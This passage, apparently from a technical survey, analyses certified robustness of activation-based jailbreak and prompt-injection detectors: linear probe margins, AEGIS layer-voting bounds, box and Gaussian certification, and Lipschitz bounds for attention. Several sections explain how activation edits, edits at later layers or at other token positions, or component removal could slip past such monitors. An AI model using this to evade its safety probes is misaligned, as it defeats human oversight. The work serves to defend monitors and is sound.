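By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, w·δ is never below −‖w‖‖δ‖. The new score is therefore at least s − ‖w‖‖δ‖, and it stays above zero as long as

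‖δ‖ < s / ‖w‖

No radius larger than s/‖w‖ would be sound, because the edit δ = −(s/‖w‖²)w has exactly that length, points straight at the boundary and brings the score to exactly zero. *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data* (2026) states this result as a lemma, and *DeepFool* (2015) used the same projection to find small changes that fool image classifiers.

The running example is a head that reads the last token's activation at layer 20, with w of length 1, and a harmful prompt that scores 4 above the threshold. The certified radius is 4, so every edit shorter than 4 leaves the prompt flagged, but one edit of length exactly 4 removes the flag.

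The divisor depends on the norm. *Robustness of classifiers to uniform ℓ_p and Gaussian noise* (2018) shows that if the attacker may change every number in the activation by up to ε, the radius is s divided by the sum of the absolute weights. For example, take s = 4 and weights with a Euclidean norm of 1. If there are 4,096 weights of equal size, each is 1/64 and the sum is 64, so changing every number by 0.0625 is enough to flip the decision. If only one weight is nonzero, the attacker has to change the corresponding number by 4. Two heads with the same Euclidean radius can therefore differ by a factor of 64 under the ℓ∞ norm.

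Developers use heads of this form. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes Anthropic's production-grade jailbreak defence, in which a linear probe screens all exchanges and passes suspicious ones to a stronger stage. The probe turns its score into a probability with a sigmoid function. Because the sigmoid always increases, a threshold on the probability is equivalent to a threshold on the score. A head that flags probabilities above 0.8 has its boundary at a score of ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.39, and the margin is measured from there. The probe can also read several layers at once by concatenating their activations, in which case the formula applies to the joint change across those layers.

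Many heads are not linear, though. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) train a probe with about 350,000 parameters that rescales each activation, applies a nonlinear function and carries a memory from token to token. Its boundary is curved, so s/‖w‖ no longer gives the distance to it. They also consider averaging the scores of the last K tokens. If the head is linear, the formula still works with s as the average score. An attacker who can edit all K activations must move each by at least s/‖w‖, and one who can edit only a single activation must move it K times as far.

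### A margin depends on the threshold

AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, but a margin also depends on the threshold. If fine-tuning lowered every score in the running example by 5, the AUROC would not change, but the harmful prompt would be 1 below the threshold and have no certified radius.

*Refusal Localizes, the Damage Relocates* fitted probes to clean models and applied them, unchanged, to versions that an attacker had fine-tuned on a few samples. The probes still ranked prompts well, with AUROC between 0.750 and 0.995 across 72 test conditions, but at the original threshold their accuracy was 60% or lower in 49 of them. A certificate computed before the fine-tuning would therefore have been worthless afterwards.

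A defender can widen every harmful margin by lowering the threshold, but this also flags more benign prompts, so a reported radius means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold. That rate may already be high. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) found that probes flagged 29% to 42% of benign prompts that sounded harmful, and that a threshold chosen on one dataset did not carry over to another.

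### Where the attacker acts

The radius of 4 covers edits to one vector, the last token's activation at layer 20. Suppose the attacker edits layer 10 instead. The ten layers in between may enlarge the edit before the head reads its effect. If they can at most triple an edit's size, the defender can certify a radius of 4/3 at layer 10. Without such a limit, the defender can't certify anything there. Certifying anything against an attacker who types text likewise requires a limit on how far the text can move the layer-20 activation.

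The head reads layer 20, so an edit at layer 25, however large, leaves the prompt's score 4 above the threshold. If the head blocks every prompt it flags, the edit doesn't help the attacker on this prompt. But the attacker could start from a prompt that the head doesn't flag and use the later layers to steer the model towards a harmful answer. The same edit could also suppress the model's refusal, which depends heavily on late layers. A head that keeps scoring tokens as the model generates them may still flag the answer, since each new token passes through layer 20.

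There is a similar gap within layer 20. Changing an earlier token's activation at that layer doesn't change the last token's activation, so the score stays the same. Attention in layer 21 can then carry the change to the last position, after the head has read that position's layer-20 activation.

### Removing the harmful component

Many attacks on activations remove a whole component, as Yu and colleagues did with the refusal feature. To compare such an edit with the radius, suppose the harmful prompt's activation has a component of 10 along w, the threshold is 6 and benign prompts average 2. The radius is 10 − 6 = 4. Removing the component takes an edit of length 10, and replacing it with the benign average takes one of length 8. Both are at least twice the radius, so the certificate covers neither.

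When the threshold is positive, completely removing the component along w always flips the decision, so no sound method can certify a radius that covers this edit, however well the model is trained. A wide margin only forces the attacker to make a larger edit.

The head can withstand edits longer than the radius in other directions. If the attacker removes a component of 10 along a direction whose cosine with w is 0.3, the score falls by 3 and the head still flags the prompt, even though the edit is 2.5 times as long as the radius. In practice, how much removing a direction hurts detection seems to depend on how the detector reads the activations. In *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026), projecting out one direction lowered the AUROC for harmful intent by 0.19 to 0.40 at the last token, from 0.999 to 0.601 in the worst case. When the detector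 pooled activations over all tokens of the raw prompt, the AUROC changed by at most 0.010.

Whether a radius of 4 is large also depends on how long the activations are. Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Safety Probes*, used a 20-step gradient search to edit activations by up to 10% of their length. In the running example, a 10% edit would exceed the radius if the activation were longer than 40. The edits lowered the scores of unsafe examples and raised those of safe ones. In all ten probe configurations, the AUROC fell to 0.002 or less, so nearly every unsafe example scored below nearly every safe one.

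This is weaker evidence of small margins than it looks. The probes separated the classes poorly even before the edits, with AUROCs of only 0.39 to 0.70, and three of the ten used a small neural network instead of a linear head. A 10% edit is also large. In 4,096 dimensions, an activation's component along a typical direction is only about 1/64 (1.6%) of its length, so an attacker who concentrates the edit on the direction the head reads can shift the activation by about six times a component of that size.

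### AEGIS and the vote across layers

*Beyond Over-Refusal* (August 2026) derives the same radius for AEGIS, its detector of hidden instructions. At each layer it monitors, AEGIS uses a unit vector in the direction

w ∝ Σ⁻¹(μ_I − μ_K)

where μ_I and μ_K are the average activations of instructions and of ordinary content, and Σ is the covariance of the instruction activations. This direction favours a large gap between the averages and a small scatter among instructions. AEGIS then sets the threshold t at a high quantile of benign scores, so that only a chosen share of benign inputs exceeds it.

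For a benign input with score S, the paper gives a radius of t − S, which follows directly from the proof above and protects against false alarms. The paper also says that w is chosen to maximize this distance, which is incorrect. Both t and S come from benign scores, so their difference depends on how widely benign content spreads along w. Moving the injected instructions further from benign content doesn't change that difference, but it does increase S − t for malicious inputs, which is the radius that matters against an attacker who wants an injected instruction to pass unnoticed.

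In its hard-voting mode, AEGIS flags an input if at least Γ of L layers flag it. The paper considers an attacker who adds the same vector δ to the activation at every layer, and claims that the ensemble's radius for a benign input is "exactly" the Γ-th smallest of the single-layer radii. Its proof shows only that the radius is at least this large. An edit shorter than the Γ-th smallest radius can flip at most Γ − 1 layers, so the ensemble's decision doesn't change. But a longer edit may not flip Γ layers, because the same δ has to cross all of their boundaries.

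Two layers are enough for a counterexample. Suppose an input is flagged only if both vote to flag it, both radii are 3, and the two weight vectors are perpendicular. The claimed radius is 3, but an edit that flips both votes needs a component of at least 3 along each weight vector, so its length is at least 3√2, or about 4.24. If the cosine between the weight vectors were 0.8, the shortest edit would have length 3.16. If they pointed in opposite directions, no edit could flip both votes. The claim would be exact for a stronger attacker who could choose a separate edit of limited length for each layer.

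Jonas and Evans (2020), in *Certifying Joint Adversarial Robustness for Model Ensembles*, pointed out that certifying each member of an ensemble separately gives a valid but loose lower bound on joint robustness. They found this approach almost useless for majority votes among many image classifiers. Finding the exact radius requires solving an optimization problem, as in *Ensemble Methods for Robust Support Vector Machines using Integer Programming* (2022), which searches for the worst shared perturbation against several hyperplanes. This would take little compute for AEGIS, because a vote of four out of seven layers involves only 35 groups of four, and a standard solver can find the shortest edit that crosses all four boundaries in each group.

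The gain over the simple bound may be small if the layers' weight vectors are similar. When Li, Yang and colleagues tested edits designed for one head on a different head at the same layer, the second head's AUROC dropped by 27 to 50 percentage points in all six available cases. Heads at different layers may have less in common, but they all detect the same thing.

A symmetric bound applies when a malicious input is edited to evade the vote. Let m be the input's signed margin, S − t, at each layer. The input evades the vote if fewer than Γ layers flag it, which means at least L − Γ + 1 layers do not. Let m* be the margin in position L − Γ + 1 when the margins are sorted from smallest to largest. An edit shorter than m* can stop only layers with margins smaller than m* from flagging the input. There are at most L − Γ such layers, so at least Γ still flag it. The radius against evasion is therefore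 at least m*. If m* is negative, the input evades the vote without any edit.

In a made-up example with three layers, the malicious input has margins of 1, 4 and 6, and the benign input lies 2, 3 and 5 below the layers' thresholds.

| Votes needed to flag | Edits up to this length cause no false alarm | Edits up to this length cannot evade the vote |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 6 |
| 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 5 | 1 |

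Requiring more votes makes false alarms harder to cause and evasion easier. The bounds are exact where a single layer determines the outcome, as with false alarms in the top row and evasion in the bottom row. A defender who reports only the benign radius would choose three votes, which is the worst setting against evasion.

By default, AEGIS adds up the layers' scores instead of counting votes. It standardizes each score by subtracting the benign mean and dividing by the benign standard deviation σ, then flags the input if the sum exceeds a threshold. The sum is a linear function of δ, so the exact radius is the distance of the sum from its threshold, divided by the length of the vector obtained by summing w/σ over the layers. Jonas and Evans make the same point about ensembles that average their members' outputs, which amount to one combined model. The default version of AEGIS therefore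 has the exact guarantee that the paper claims for hard voting.

These radii don't apply directly to the attacker in the paper's threat model, who can only insert text and has no access to the model. Inserted text changes each layer's activation by a different vector, and the paper doesn't bound the size of those changes. Its experiments measure detection instead. Over eight types of attack on Qwen3-4B, AEGIS missed at most 0.21% of injected instructions and flagged 2.9% of benign inputs. The paper's text gives the rate for benign inputs as 0.29%, but the overall accuracy of about 98.5% fits 2.9%.

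The paper also derives an upper bound on the probability of a false alarm, assuming that the layers make errors independently. With three layers, two votes needed to raise an alarm and a 10% error rate per layer, the bound is 14.6%, which is higher than the error rate of a single layer. The exact probability under the same assumption is 2.8%.

### Certifying a whole region of harm

A ball around one activation covers small edits to one prompt. Kezins and colleagues (May 2026) tried to certify a region that represents a whole category of harm. They trained three classifiers, built on BERT, GPT-2 and Llama-3.1-8B, and drew boxes around the final activations of 10,000 toxic records.

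For a linear head, checking every point in a box takes one pass over the weights. In a box where each coordinate h_i lies between l_i and u_i, the lowest possible score is

z_min = Σ min(w_i l_i, w_i u_i) + b

The coordinates of a box vary independently, so the minimum of the weighted sum over the box, z_min, can be found by minimizing each term separately. A term with a positive weight is smallest at the lower end of its coordinate's range, and a term with a negative weight is smallest at the upper end. If z_min is above the threshold, the whole box is certified. Otherwise the corner that attains z_min is a counterexample. The calculation is exact, and for a box of equal width in every coordinate it reproduces the ℓ∞ radius.

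Kezins and colleagues rotated each box to fit the data more tightly and applied the same rotation to the weights, which leaves the scores unchanged. They also tried several smaller boxes around clusters of activations. Their "optimal" threshold best balances detections against false alarms on 200 test records, and their "pessimistic" threshold is the lowest score among the 100 harmful records in that set. Every box configuration contained a counterexample for all three classifiers at both thresholds.

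| | BERT | GPT-2 | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AUROC on the test records | 0.956 | 0.823 | 0.994 |
| Optimal threshold | 0.48 | 0.37 | 0.80 |
| Pessimistic threshold | 0.13 | 0.15 | 0.80 |
| Lowest score of a known harmful record | 0.070 | 0.002 | 0.003 |
| Harmful test records flagged, optimal threshold | 86% | 85% | 100% |
| Mixture coverage, optimal threshold | 55% | 90% | 80% |
| Mixture coverage, pessimistic threshold | 100% | 98% | 80% |

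The single boxes had to fail because each contains all the records used to draw it, including the misclassified ones. Running the classifier on the 10,000 records would have revealed the failure without verification. The result was less predictable with several boxes, since clustering can leave outlying records outside every box.

Even a classifier that flagged all 10,000 records might well have failed certification. The worst point of a box is a corner, where every coordinate is at an extreme. In 4,096 dimensions, a corner is 64 times as far from the centre as the middle of a face is, and real prompts are unlikely to produce activations near it. Some boxes also enclosed benign activations. The GPT-2 box had a precision of 56%, so even a perfect classifier would have failed there, because it would give the benign activations low scores. The counterexamples prove that the certificate doesn't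 hold, but not that any prompt could exploit the failure. Kezins and colleagues note that they can't turn a counterexample back into text.

The boxes also left out many harmful prompts. Kezins and colleagues built the Llama box from 9,900 harmful records, but only 23% of 100 new harmful records fell inside it, even though the classifier's AUROC was 0.9937. Even a successful certificate would have covered less than a quarter of new harmful examples from the same dataset. They conclude that Llama's representations of harm occupy a large, dispersed region.

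Much of this could be an effect of dimension. On any one coordinate, a new point has a 2/9,901 chance of falling outside the range of 9,900 earlier points from the same distribution. A Llama activation has 4,096 coordinates, so if they were independent, only about 44% of new points would stay within range on all of them. For the standard GPT-2, which has 768 coordinates, the figure would be 86%, close to the 83% that Kezins and colleagues measured. Llama's measured 23% is well below 44%, perhaps because they fitted the rotation to the same 9,900 points, which makes the box too narrow in directions where those points happened to vary little.

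The second method replaces the boxes with a mixture of Gaussian distributions (multidimensional bell curves) fitted to the harmful activations. A linear head turns each Gaussian into a one-dimensional bell curve of scores. If those scores have mean μ and standard deviation σ, and the threshold corresponds to a score of t, the share above the threshold is Φ((μ − t)/σ), where Φ is the cumulative standard normal distribution. Averaging the shares, weighted by each Gaussian's proportion of the mixture, gives coverage of 55% for BERT, 90% for GPT-2 and 80% for Llama at the optimal threshold.

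These percentages describe the fitted distribution, and the fit looks doubtful. GPT-2 has the lowest AUROC of the three classifiers but the highest coverage. Llama flagged all 100 harmful test records, yet its modelled coverage is 80%. Llama's mixture ignores correlations between coordinates because estimating them for several components was infeasible in so many dimensions. BERT reaches 100% coverage at the pessimistic threshold of 0.13, even though one of the known harmful records scores 0.070.

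Even a better fit would not turn coverage into a worst-case guarantee, since an attacker can aim for the uncovered part. The linear radius does give a worst-case guarantee for these classifiers, but only within a ball around the activation of each harmful record that scores above the threshold. The ball's radius equals the record's margin, and the classifier flags every point inside it. The guarantee covers a new harmful prompt only if its activation falls inside one of these balls.

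## Carrying a margin through the layers with Lipschitz constants

In the running example, the harmful prompt has a margin of 4 at layer 20, but an attacker may change the embeddings rather than the layer-20 activation. Suppose the defender can prove that the 20 layers between the two multiply the length of any change by at most L. Then an embedding edit δ moves the layer-20 activation by at most L‖δ‖, so the prompt stays flagged whenever L‖δ‖ is less than 4.

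Any such L is an upper bound on the network's Lipschitz constant, so that

‖F(x) − F(y)‖ ≤ L‖x − y‖

for every pair of inputs x and y.

### The Lipschitz-margin theorem

Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018), in *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, used this inequality to certify classifiers with several output scores. Let M be the gap between the score of the correct class, t, and the highest score of any rival. A perturbation δ cannot change the decision if

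‖δ‖ < M / (√2 · L)

The proof takes three steps.

1. Let Δ = F(x + δ) − F(x) be the change in the scores. By the definition of L, its length is at most L‖δ‖.
2. The lead of class t over a rival i changes by Δ_t − Δ_i. This is the dot product of Δ with a vector that has 1 in position t, −1 in position i and 0 elsewhere, and that vector has length √2.
3. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the lead shrinks by at most √2 · L‖δ‖. If this is less than M, class t stays ahead of every rival.

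Here M is a difference between scores, whereas a representation margin is a distance. For a linear safety head the two are easy to connect. The head has only one score, s, so the factor √2 disappears. A change in the embeddings moves the activation by at most L‖δ‖ and the score by at most ‖w‖L‖δ‖. The certified radius at the embeddings is therefore s/(‖w‖L), or

r = m / L

where m = s/‖w‖ is the representation margin.

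### Multiplying the constants of the layers

Computing the exact Lipschitz constant is NP-hard even for plain fully connected networks, so defenders usually bound each layer separately and multiply the results. If f has constant L_f and g has constant L_g, then

‖g(f(x)) − g(f(y))‖ ≤ L_g‖f(x) − f(y)‖ ≤ L_g L_f‖x − y‖

The Lipschitz constant of a matrix multiplication is the matrix's largest singular value, which is the most it can stretch any vector. If a network adds the outputs of two functions, their constants add too.

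For a margin m at layer 20, the radius at the embeddings is m divided by the product of 20 Lipschitz constants. The table shows how strongly the radius depends on the amplification per layer.

| Amplification per layer | Product over 20 layers | Radius with margin 4 | Radius with margin 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3,325 | 0.0012 | 0.0024 |
| 1.4 | 837 | 0.0048 | 0.0096 |
| 1.05 | 2.65 | 1.5 | 3.0 |

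Doubling the margin doubles the radius. Reducing the amplification from 1.5 to 1.45 per layer has nearly the same effect, because the reduction compounds 20 times. The radius in the first row is also tiny. An edit of length 0.0012, spread evenly over the 4,096 numbers of one embedding, changes each by about 0.00002.

The certified radius depends on the ratio of the margin to the Lipschitz constant, and training can raise both. If training doubles the margin from 4 to 8 but raises the amplification per layer from 1.5 to 1.6, the radius falls from 0.0012 to 0.0007. Neither the circuit-breaker loss nor the triplet loss has a term that limits amplification, so a wider margin after training with either loss doesn't imply a larger certified radius.

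*Lipschitz Thinking*, an October 2026 review by Brau, Piras and colleagues, compares two image classifiers on the same photograph. An ordinary network, ResNet-56, had a margin of 10.2 between its top two scores but lost all of it within a distance of about 0.07. A network built to have a Lipschitz constant of 1 had a certified radius of about 0.24, which by the theorem corresponds to a margin of 0.34. The second network's decision was provably safe over more than three times the distance at which ResNet-56 lost its margin, even though its own margin was 30 times smaller.

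Tsuzuku and colleagues' Lipschitz-margin training targets the ratio directly. During training, it adds √2 · cL to the score of every rival class, where c is the radius the developer wants and L is a bound computed from the current weights. Training can then reduce the loss either by widening the margin or by lowering L. The method takes about as much extra computation as adding one example to each training batch. But a very large c would push the model towards a useless solution that is perfectly robust because it gives the same answer to every input.

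They also measured how much the product rule overestimates. For a small image classifier with ordinary training, the computed bound was about 40 times the largest gradient they found. The certified radii were roughly 80 times smaller than the smallest successful perturbations found by an attack. Much of this looseness comes from assuming that the direction each layer stretches most is also the direction the next layer stretches most.

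### Why attention has no global constant

In a transformer, the product rule fails at the first attention block. An attention head computes an output for the token at position i from the input vectors x_j:

output_i = V Σ_j P_ij x_j

where the weights P_ij are a softmax, over j, of the scores x_i · A x_j. The softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1. A and V are matrices learned in training.

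Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2021), in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention*, proved that no finite constant covers all inputs to this function. A one-dimensional example with A = V = 1 shows why. Suppose there are three tokens, with values 0, R and −R. The first token's scores are all zero, so it attends equally to all three and its output is their average, 0. If its value rises slightly above zero, its attention shifts towards R and away from −R. The further apart these two are, the faster the output changes. At zero, the rate of change is the variance of the three values plus 1/3, or

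(2R² + 1)/3

The rate is 1 for R = 1, 67 for R = 10 and 6,667 for R = 100. Since R has no upper limit, neither does the rate. The general proof has the same structure, and adding bias terms to the queries and keys doesn't change the result.

The feed-forward blocks of Llama-type models have a similar problem, because they multiply two functions of the input with each other.

### Normalization, prompt length and residual connections

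Attention has a finite Lipschitz constant if its inputs are bounded. Transformers bound them by rescaling each token's vector before each block. The common version of this step, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its root-mean-square size and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned number. If those learned numbers are all 1, every 4,096-dimensional vector has length 64 after this step.

For n tokens of length at most R, Castin, Ablin and Peyré (2024), in *How Smooth Is Attention?*, proved that the constant of one head with the causal mask used in language models is at most

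√3 · ‖V‖ · √(‖A‖²R⁴(n + 1) + n)

where ‖V‖ and ‖A‖ are largest singular values. The bound grows with the square root of the prompt's length. This growth is unavoidable in the worst case, since Castin and colleagues also constructed inputs to unmasked attention for which the constant is at least √(n − 1)/2 at any realistic length. The reason is that many tokens may attend to the same one. If an attacker moves that token by 1, the outputs at n positions each move by about 1, and together they form a change of length √n.

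Even this much tighter bound is very large. For a 100-token prompt with token vectors of length 64, a head dimension of 128, and query, key and value matrices with largest singular value 1, the formula gives about 6,300 for a single head. The first row of the table assumed 1.5 for a whole layer. Multiplying the single-head bound over 20 layers gives about 10⁷⁶, before counting the other heads or the feed-forward blocks.

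This number comes mostly from R and may be pessimistic for typical inputs. Castin and colleagues show that, for almost every fixed arrangement of tokens, the local constant stops growing with R once the token vectors are long enough. But a certificate must also cover the exceptional arrangements, because an attacker can look for them.

On extracts of up to 100 tokens, the measured local constants of attention layers in BERT and in a randomly initialized GPT-2 also grew more slowly with length n, at roughly n^(1/4). But in the trained GPT-2, growth was sometimes faster than √n, apparently because the token vectors of longer inputs had larger norms after normalization.

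Multiplying the constants across layers loosens the bound further. Suppose every token in a 100-token prompt puts all its attention on the first token in every layer, with fixed attention weights and no residual connections. Each layer then has a constant of √100 = 10, so the product over 20 layers is 10²⁰. The true constant of the stack is only 10, because the first layer copies the attacker's change to all 100 positions and each later layer copies it again.

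Normalization bounds the input to attention, but its own Lipschitz constant is large when activations are small. RMSNorm can amplify a small edit perpendicular to the activation by up to 1 divided by the activation's root-mean-square size, so a size of 0.1 allows tenfold amplification. Implementations usually add a small number to the denominator, which makes the constant finite. If that number is 10⁻⁵ and is added under the square root, the constant is about 316.

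Residual connections add to the problem. If a block has constant c, adding its output to its input gives a combined constant of at most 1 + c. Each layer has two such blocks, so limiting amplification to 1.5 per layer would require each block to have a constant of only about 0.22. If every block had a constant of 1, the bound over 20 layers would be 2⁴⁰, or about a trillion. Luo and colleagues derive a more general bound for networks with skip connections, which adds up the products of the constants along every path from input to output. For a plain stack of residual blocks, this sum equals the product of the terms 1 + c, so the bound is no tighter.

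The rule also doesn't account for cancellation. A block that outputs −x/2 has a constant of 1/2, so the rule gives 1.5 for the combination. The true value is 0.5, because adding the block's output to x leaves x/2.

### Local constants and where they must hold

A global constant has to cover inputs that no attacker within the budget could reach. A defender certifying one prompt needs only a local constant, which covers a region around that prompt. The local constant at a single point is the largest singular value of the Jacobian, the matrix of all partial derivatives of the outputs with respect to the inputs, and the constant over a ball is the maximum of that value across the ball.

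If L(ρ) is a valid Lipschitz bound throughout a ball of radius ρ around the prompt's embeddings, the certified radius is the smaller of ρ and m/L(ρ), where m is the margin. Suppose the margin is 4 and the bound is 20 in a ball of radius 0.1. The quotient is 0.2, but the certified radius is only 0.1, because the constant might be larger outside the ball. If the bound is 40 in a ball of radius 0.5, the quotient and the certified radius are both 0.1. The certified radius is largest for a ball between these two sizes, where ρ equals m/L(ρ).

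In a deep network, the defender also has to know the region of activations the attacker can reach at each layer, since that layer's bound must hold throughout the region. Interval and linear methods compute such regions explicitly.

Hu, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *SpecFormer*, derived a bound for attention in vision models that does hold throughout a ball:

n(n + 1) · (‖X‖ + ρ)² · (‖W_V‖‖W_Q‖‖W_K‖ + ‖W_V‖)

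Here X contains all the input vectors, ‖X‖ is the square root of the sum of their squared entries, and the W matrices produce the values, queries and keys. The bound is valid but extremely loose. With the same numbers as before and a small ρ, it gives about 8 billion for one head, compared with about 12,600 from the unmasked version of Castin and colleagues' bound.

A sharper analysis starts with the softmax. Many papers took its Lipschitz constant to be 1, which is safe but loose, and at least one used 1/4. Nair (2025), in *Softmax is 1/2-Lipschitz*, proved that the constant is exactly 1/2 in every ℓp norm, so certificates that rely on 1/4 would be unsound. The worst case occurs when two tokens split nearly all the attention equally.

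Yudin, Kudriashov and colleagues (2025), in *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution*, used the softmax's Jacobian to bound the Jacobian of an entire head:

‖J‖ ≤ ‖V‖ · (‖P‖ + 2‖X‖²‖A‖ · max_i ‖M(P_i)‖)

In this formula, ‖X‖ is the largest singular value of the input matrix. The first term covers changes in the vectors that the head averages, and the second covers changes in the attention weights. M(P_i) is the softmax's Jacobian for token i. Its size is at most p₁(1 − p₁ + p₂), where p₁ and p₂ are the two largest weights. This bound is largest, at 0.5, when two tokens share the attention equally, so a head is most sensitive in that case. The bound is 0.01 if 100 tokens share the attention equally, and close to 0 if one token has almost all of it.

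On 5,000 ImageNet photographs, this bound was tighter than the earlier ones across the heads and layers of a large vision transformer with 196 tokens. In the worst case it grows faster than √n, but on real inputs the softmax term was small enough to more than offset this growth.

The formula applies to a single input, but the attacker can change the attention weights. If a head divides its attention 98% to 2% between two tokens, the softmax term is about 0.04. Changing the difference between their scores by 3.9 can make the split even, which raises the term to 0.5, nearly 13 times as much. A certificate would need the maximum of the whole expression over the ball. Yudin and colleagues note that continuity gives a local bound in some neighbourhood of the input, but it doesn't alone determine the neighbourhood's size.

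They also trained vision transformers with a penalty on this term. The penalty lowered the local constants but made the models only slightly harder to attack. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs, accuracy under a strong combination of attacks rose from 2.1% to 3.6%, while accuracy on unmodified images fell from 91.1% to 88.8%.

### Why sampled estimates do not certify

A certificate requires an upper bound on the Lipschitz constant, but the natural ways to measure the constant give lower bounds. For example, taking the largest gradient over many sampled points may miss a steeper point between them. If the true constant is 100 and the largest sampled gradient is 30, a margin of 4 appears to give a radius of 4/30 ≈ 0.13, but the theorem guarantees only 4/100 = 0.04.

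Power iteration has the same problem for a single matrix. It repeatedly multiplies a random vector by the matrix and its transpose, and its estimate approaches the largest singular value from below, so stopping early makes every radius too large. Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term to turn the estimate into an upper bound, but with one random starting vector they guarantee only about a 20% probability that the bound holds. This probability rises quickly towards 1 with more starting vectors. A full singular value decomposition avoids the issue but takes more computation.

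Brau and colleagues describe work by Tobler, Syeda and Murray, who found implementation errors of this sort in the reference code of GloRo, a well-known certification method for image classifiers. In one demonstration, the code certified 98.42% of test images of handwritten digits at radius 1.58, but attacks within that distance succeeded on a larger share of the images. Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof about exact real numbers, especially when developers reduce numerical precision to save computation.

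A large sampled gradient can still rule out a useful certificate before anyone tries to prove one. If a point in the ball has a gradient of size 1,000, any Lipschitz bound for that ball must be at least 1,000, so a margin of 4 can certify a radius of at most 0.004 by this method.

### Training transformers under a Lipschitz constraint

Developers can build a transformer with a small Lipschitz constant instead of bounding the constant of a finished one. Newhouse, Hess and colleagues (2025), in *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Bounds*, made four main changes to the architecture and its training.

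- After every training step, they limited the singular values of the weight matrices.
- They replaced each residual sum x + block(x) with a weighted average, ((N − 1)/N)x + (1/N)block(x), where N is the number of layers. If the block has a constant of at most 1, so does the average.
- They divided the attention scores by the head dimension d instead of √d, which gives attention a constant of 1 for inputs of size at most 1.
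- They removed layer normalization.

A small model with a Lipschitz constant below 2 reached 60% accuracy at predicting the next character of Shakespeare's text. Its validation loss was 1.29, lower than a standard baseline's 1.47, although the baseline may not have been carefully tuned. The task is also easy compared with modelling general text.

Models with 145 million parameters, trained to predict the next token of internet text, had much more difficulty.

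| Upper bound on the Lipschitz constant | Accuracy | Largest activation entry observed |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 21.2% | 14 |
| 10¹⁰⁵ | 34.8% | 71 |
| 10¹¹⁰ | 36.5% | 292 |
| 10²⁶⁴ | 39.5% | 160 |
| None (baseline) | 39.4% | 148,480 |

The model with a bound of 10 had a loss of 5.05, compared with 3.28 for the baseline. This means it was about as uncertain, on average, as if choosing among 156 equally likely tokens, compared with 27 for the baseline. The model that matched the baseline needed four times as much training text. Its bound of 10²⁶⁴ would turn a margin of 4 into a radius of 4 × 10⁻²⁶⁴, and the certificate is vacuous because ordinary 32-bit numbers cannot represent an edit that small.

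The true constant may be far smaller. Newhouse and colleagues point out that the largest activation entry was only 160, so the model operates far from the worst case. But this is weak evidence about robustness, because small activations can still change quickly. For example, a function whose values stay between 0 and 1 can be arbitrarily steep.

Rescaling can also lower a constant without making a model more robust. Dividing the last constrained model's output scores by 10²⁶⁴ would reduce its bound to 1 but leave its certified radii unchanged.

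Newhouse and colleagues measure a change to the prompt by the largest root-mean-square change to any one token, so an attacker can move every token by the full budget at once. If the activations had a bound of 10, a margin of 4 would give a radius of 0.4 for each token's embedding, in Euclidean distance. The model with a bound of 10 probably amplifies changes to the activations less than tenfold, because its bound also covers a final step that multiplies the output scores by 8. A safety head reads the activations before that step.

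### The case for constrained architectures

Brau and colleagues know of no transformer with certified radii comparable to those of convolutional networks. They consider Lipschitz constraints on transformers better suited to stabilizing training than to certification. Still, there are good reasons to keep trying to certify transformers this way.

Kim and colleagues replace the dot products in attention with negative squared distances between queries and keys, and use the same matrix to compute both. Their version has a global Lipschitz constant, although the bound still grows roughly with √n log n in Euclidean distance, where n is the sequence length. Other designs normalize the queries and keys first.

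Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, avoid the growth with prompt length for part of the input. Their attention layer updates a token x, the query, by

x′ = x − η Σ_j P_j A x_j

where the x_j are the other tokens, called the context, and the weights P_j are a softmax of the scores x · A x_j. The sum is the gradient of a convex function of x, so the update is one step of gradient descent. With a small enough step size η, such a step never moves two points further apart. The layer therefore has a constant of 1 with respect to the query, for a fixed context of any length. The ordinary rule for residual connections would have given more than 1, because it ignores the cancellation that the minus sign produces.

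The context has a separate constant, C, which is finite but depends on the size of the inputs and on the network's depth. If an attacker changes both, the output moves by at most

(distance the query moves) + C · (average distance the context tokens move)

An attacker who controls the whole prompt can use both terms, so a certificate needs more than the constant of 1 for the query. Furuya and colleagues prove that C exists but don't show that it is small.

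They also prove that these networks can approximate, as closely as desired, any single-score function with a Lipschitz constant of 1 in the query and C in the context, for inputs in a bounded region. Lipschitz constraints therefore don't prevent a transformer from representing a robust classifier if one exists. The theorem doesn't guarantee that training will find it, or that a network of practical size will be enough.

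Experiments with simpler networks are encouraging. Newhouse and colleagues trained two small image classifiers to the same accuracy of about 45%, one with a Lipschitz bound of 15 and the other with a bound of 7,619. The classifier with the lower bound remained accurate under considerably larger attacks. Brau and colleagues discuss LipNeXt, a design for image networks with a Lipschitz constant of 1 and up to billions of parameters. It mixes information between positions by shifting it instead of using attention. Training on generated images has raised the certified accuracy of some constrained networks by up to 8 percentage points. Once the constant is known, certifying an input takes a single pass through the network.

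For jailbreaks, the most promising use may be a separate safety classifier. The poor results on internet text are for a model that has to predict language, which is much harder than deciding whether a request is harmful. A developer could leave the language model unconstrained and train a smaller constrained network that takes the same prompt as input and blocks harmful requests. The certificate would then cover the blocking decision, however sensitive the language model is. Brau and colleagues cite an existing version of this idea for discrete text, a method by Abad Rocamora, Chrysos and Cevher that bounds each layer's constant with respect to an edit distance and certifies robustness to a number of edits in one pass.

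Even for a perfect classifier, the certified radii of a harmful and a benign prompt cannot add up to more than the distance between the prompts, since otherwise some point would need both labels. This distance can be small, as with Wang and colleagues' rewritten prompts, which ask about making bread instead of a bomb. If the prompts differ in a single token, the distance between the two tokens' embeddings limits both radii, whatever the architecture.

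## Bounding every reachable activation layer by layer

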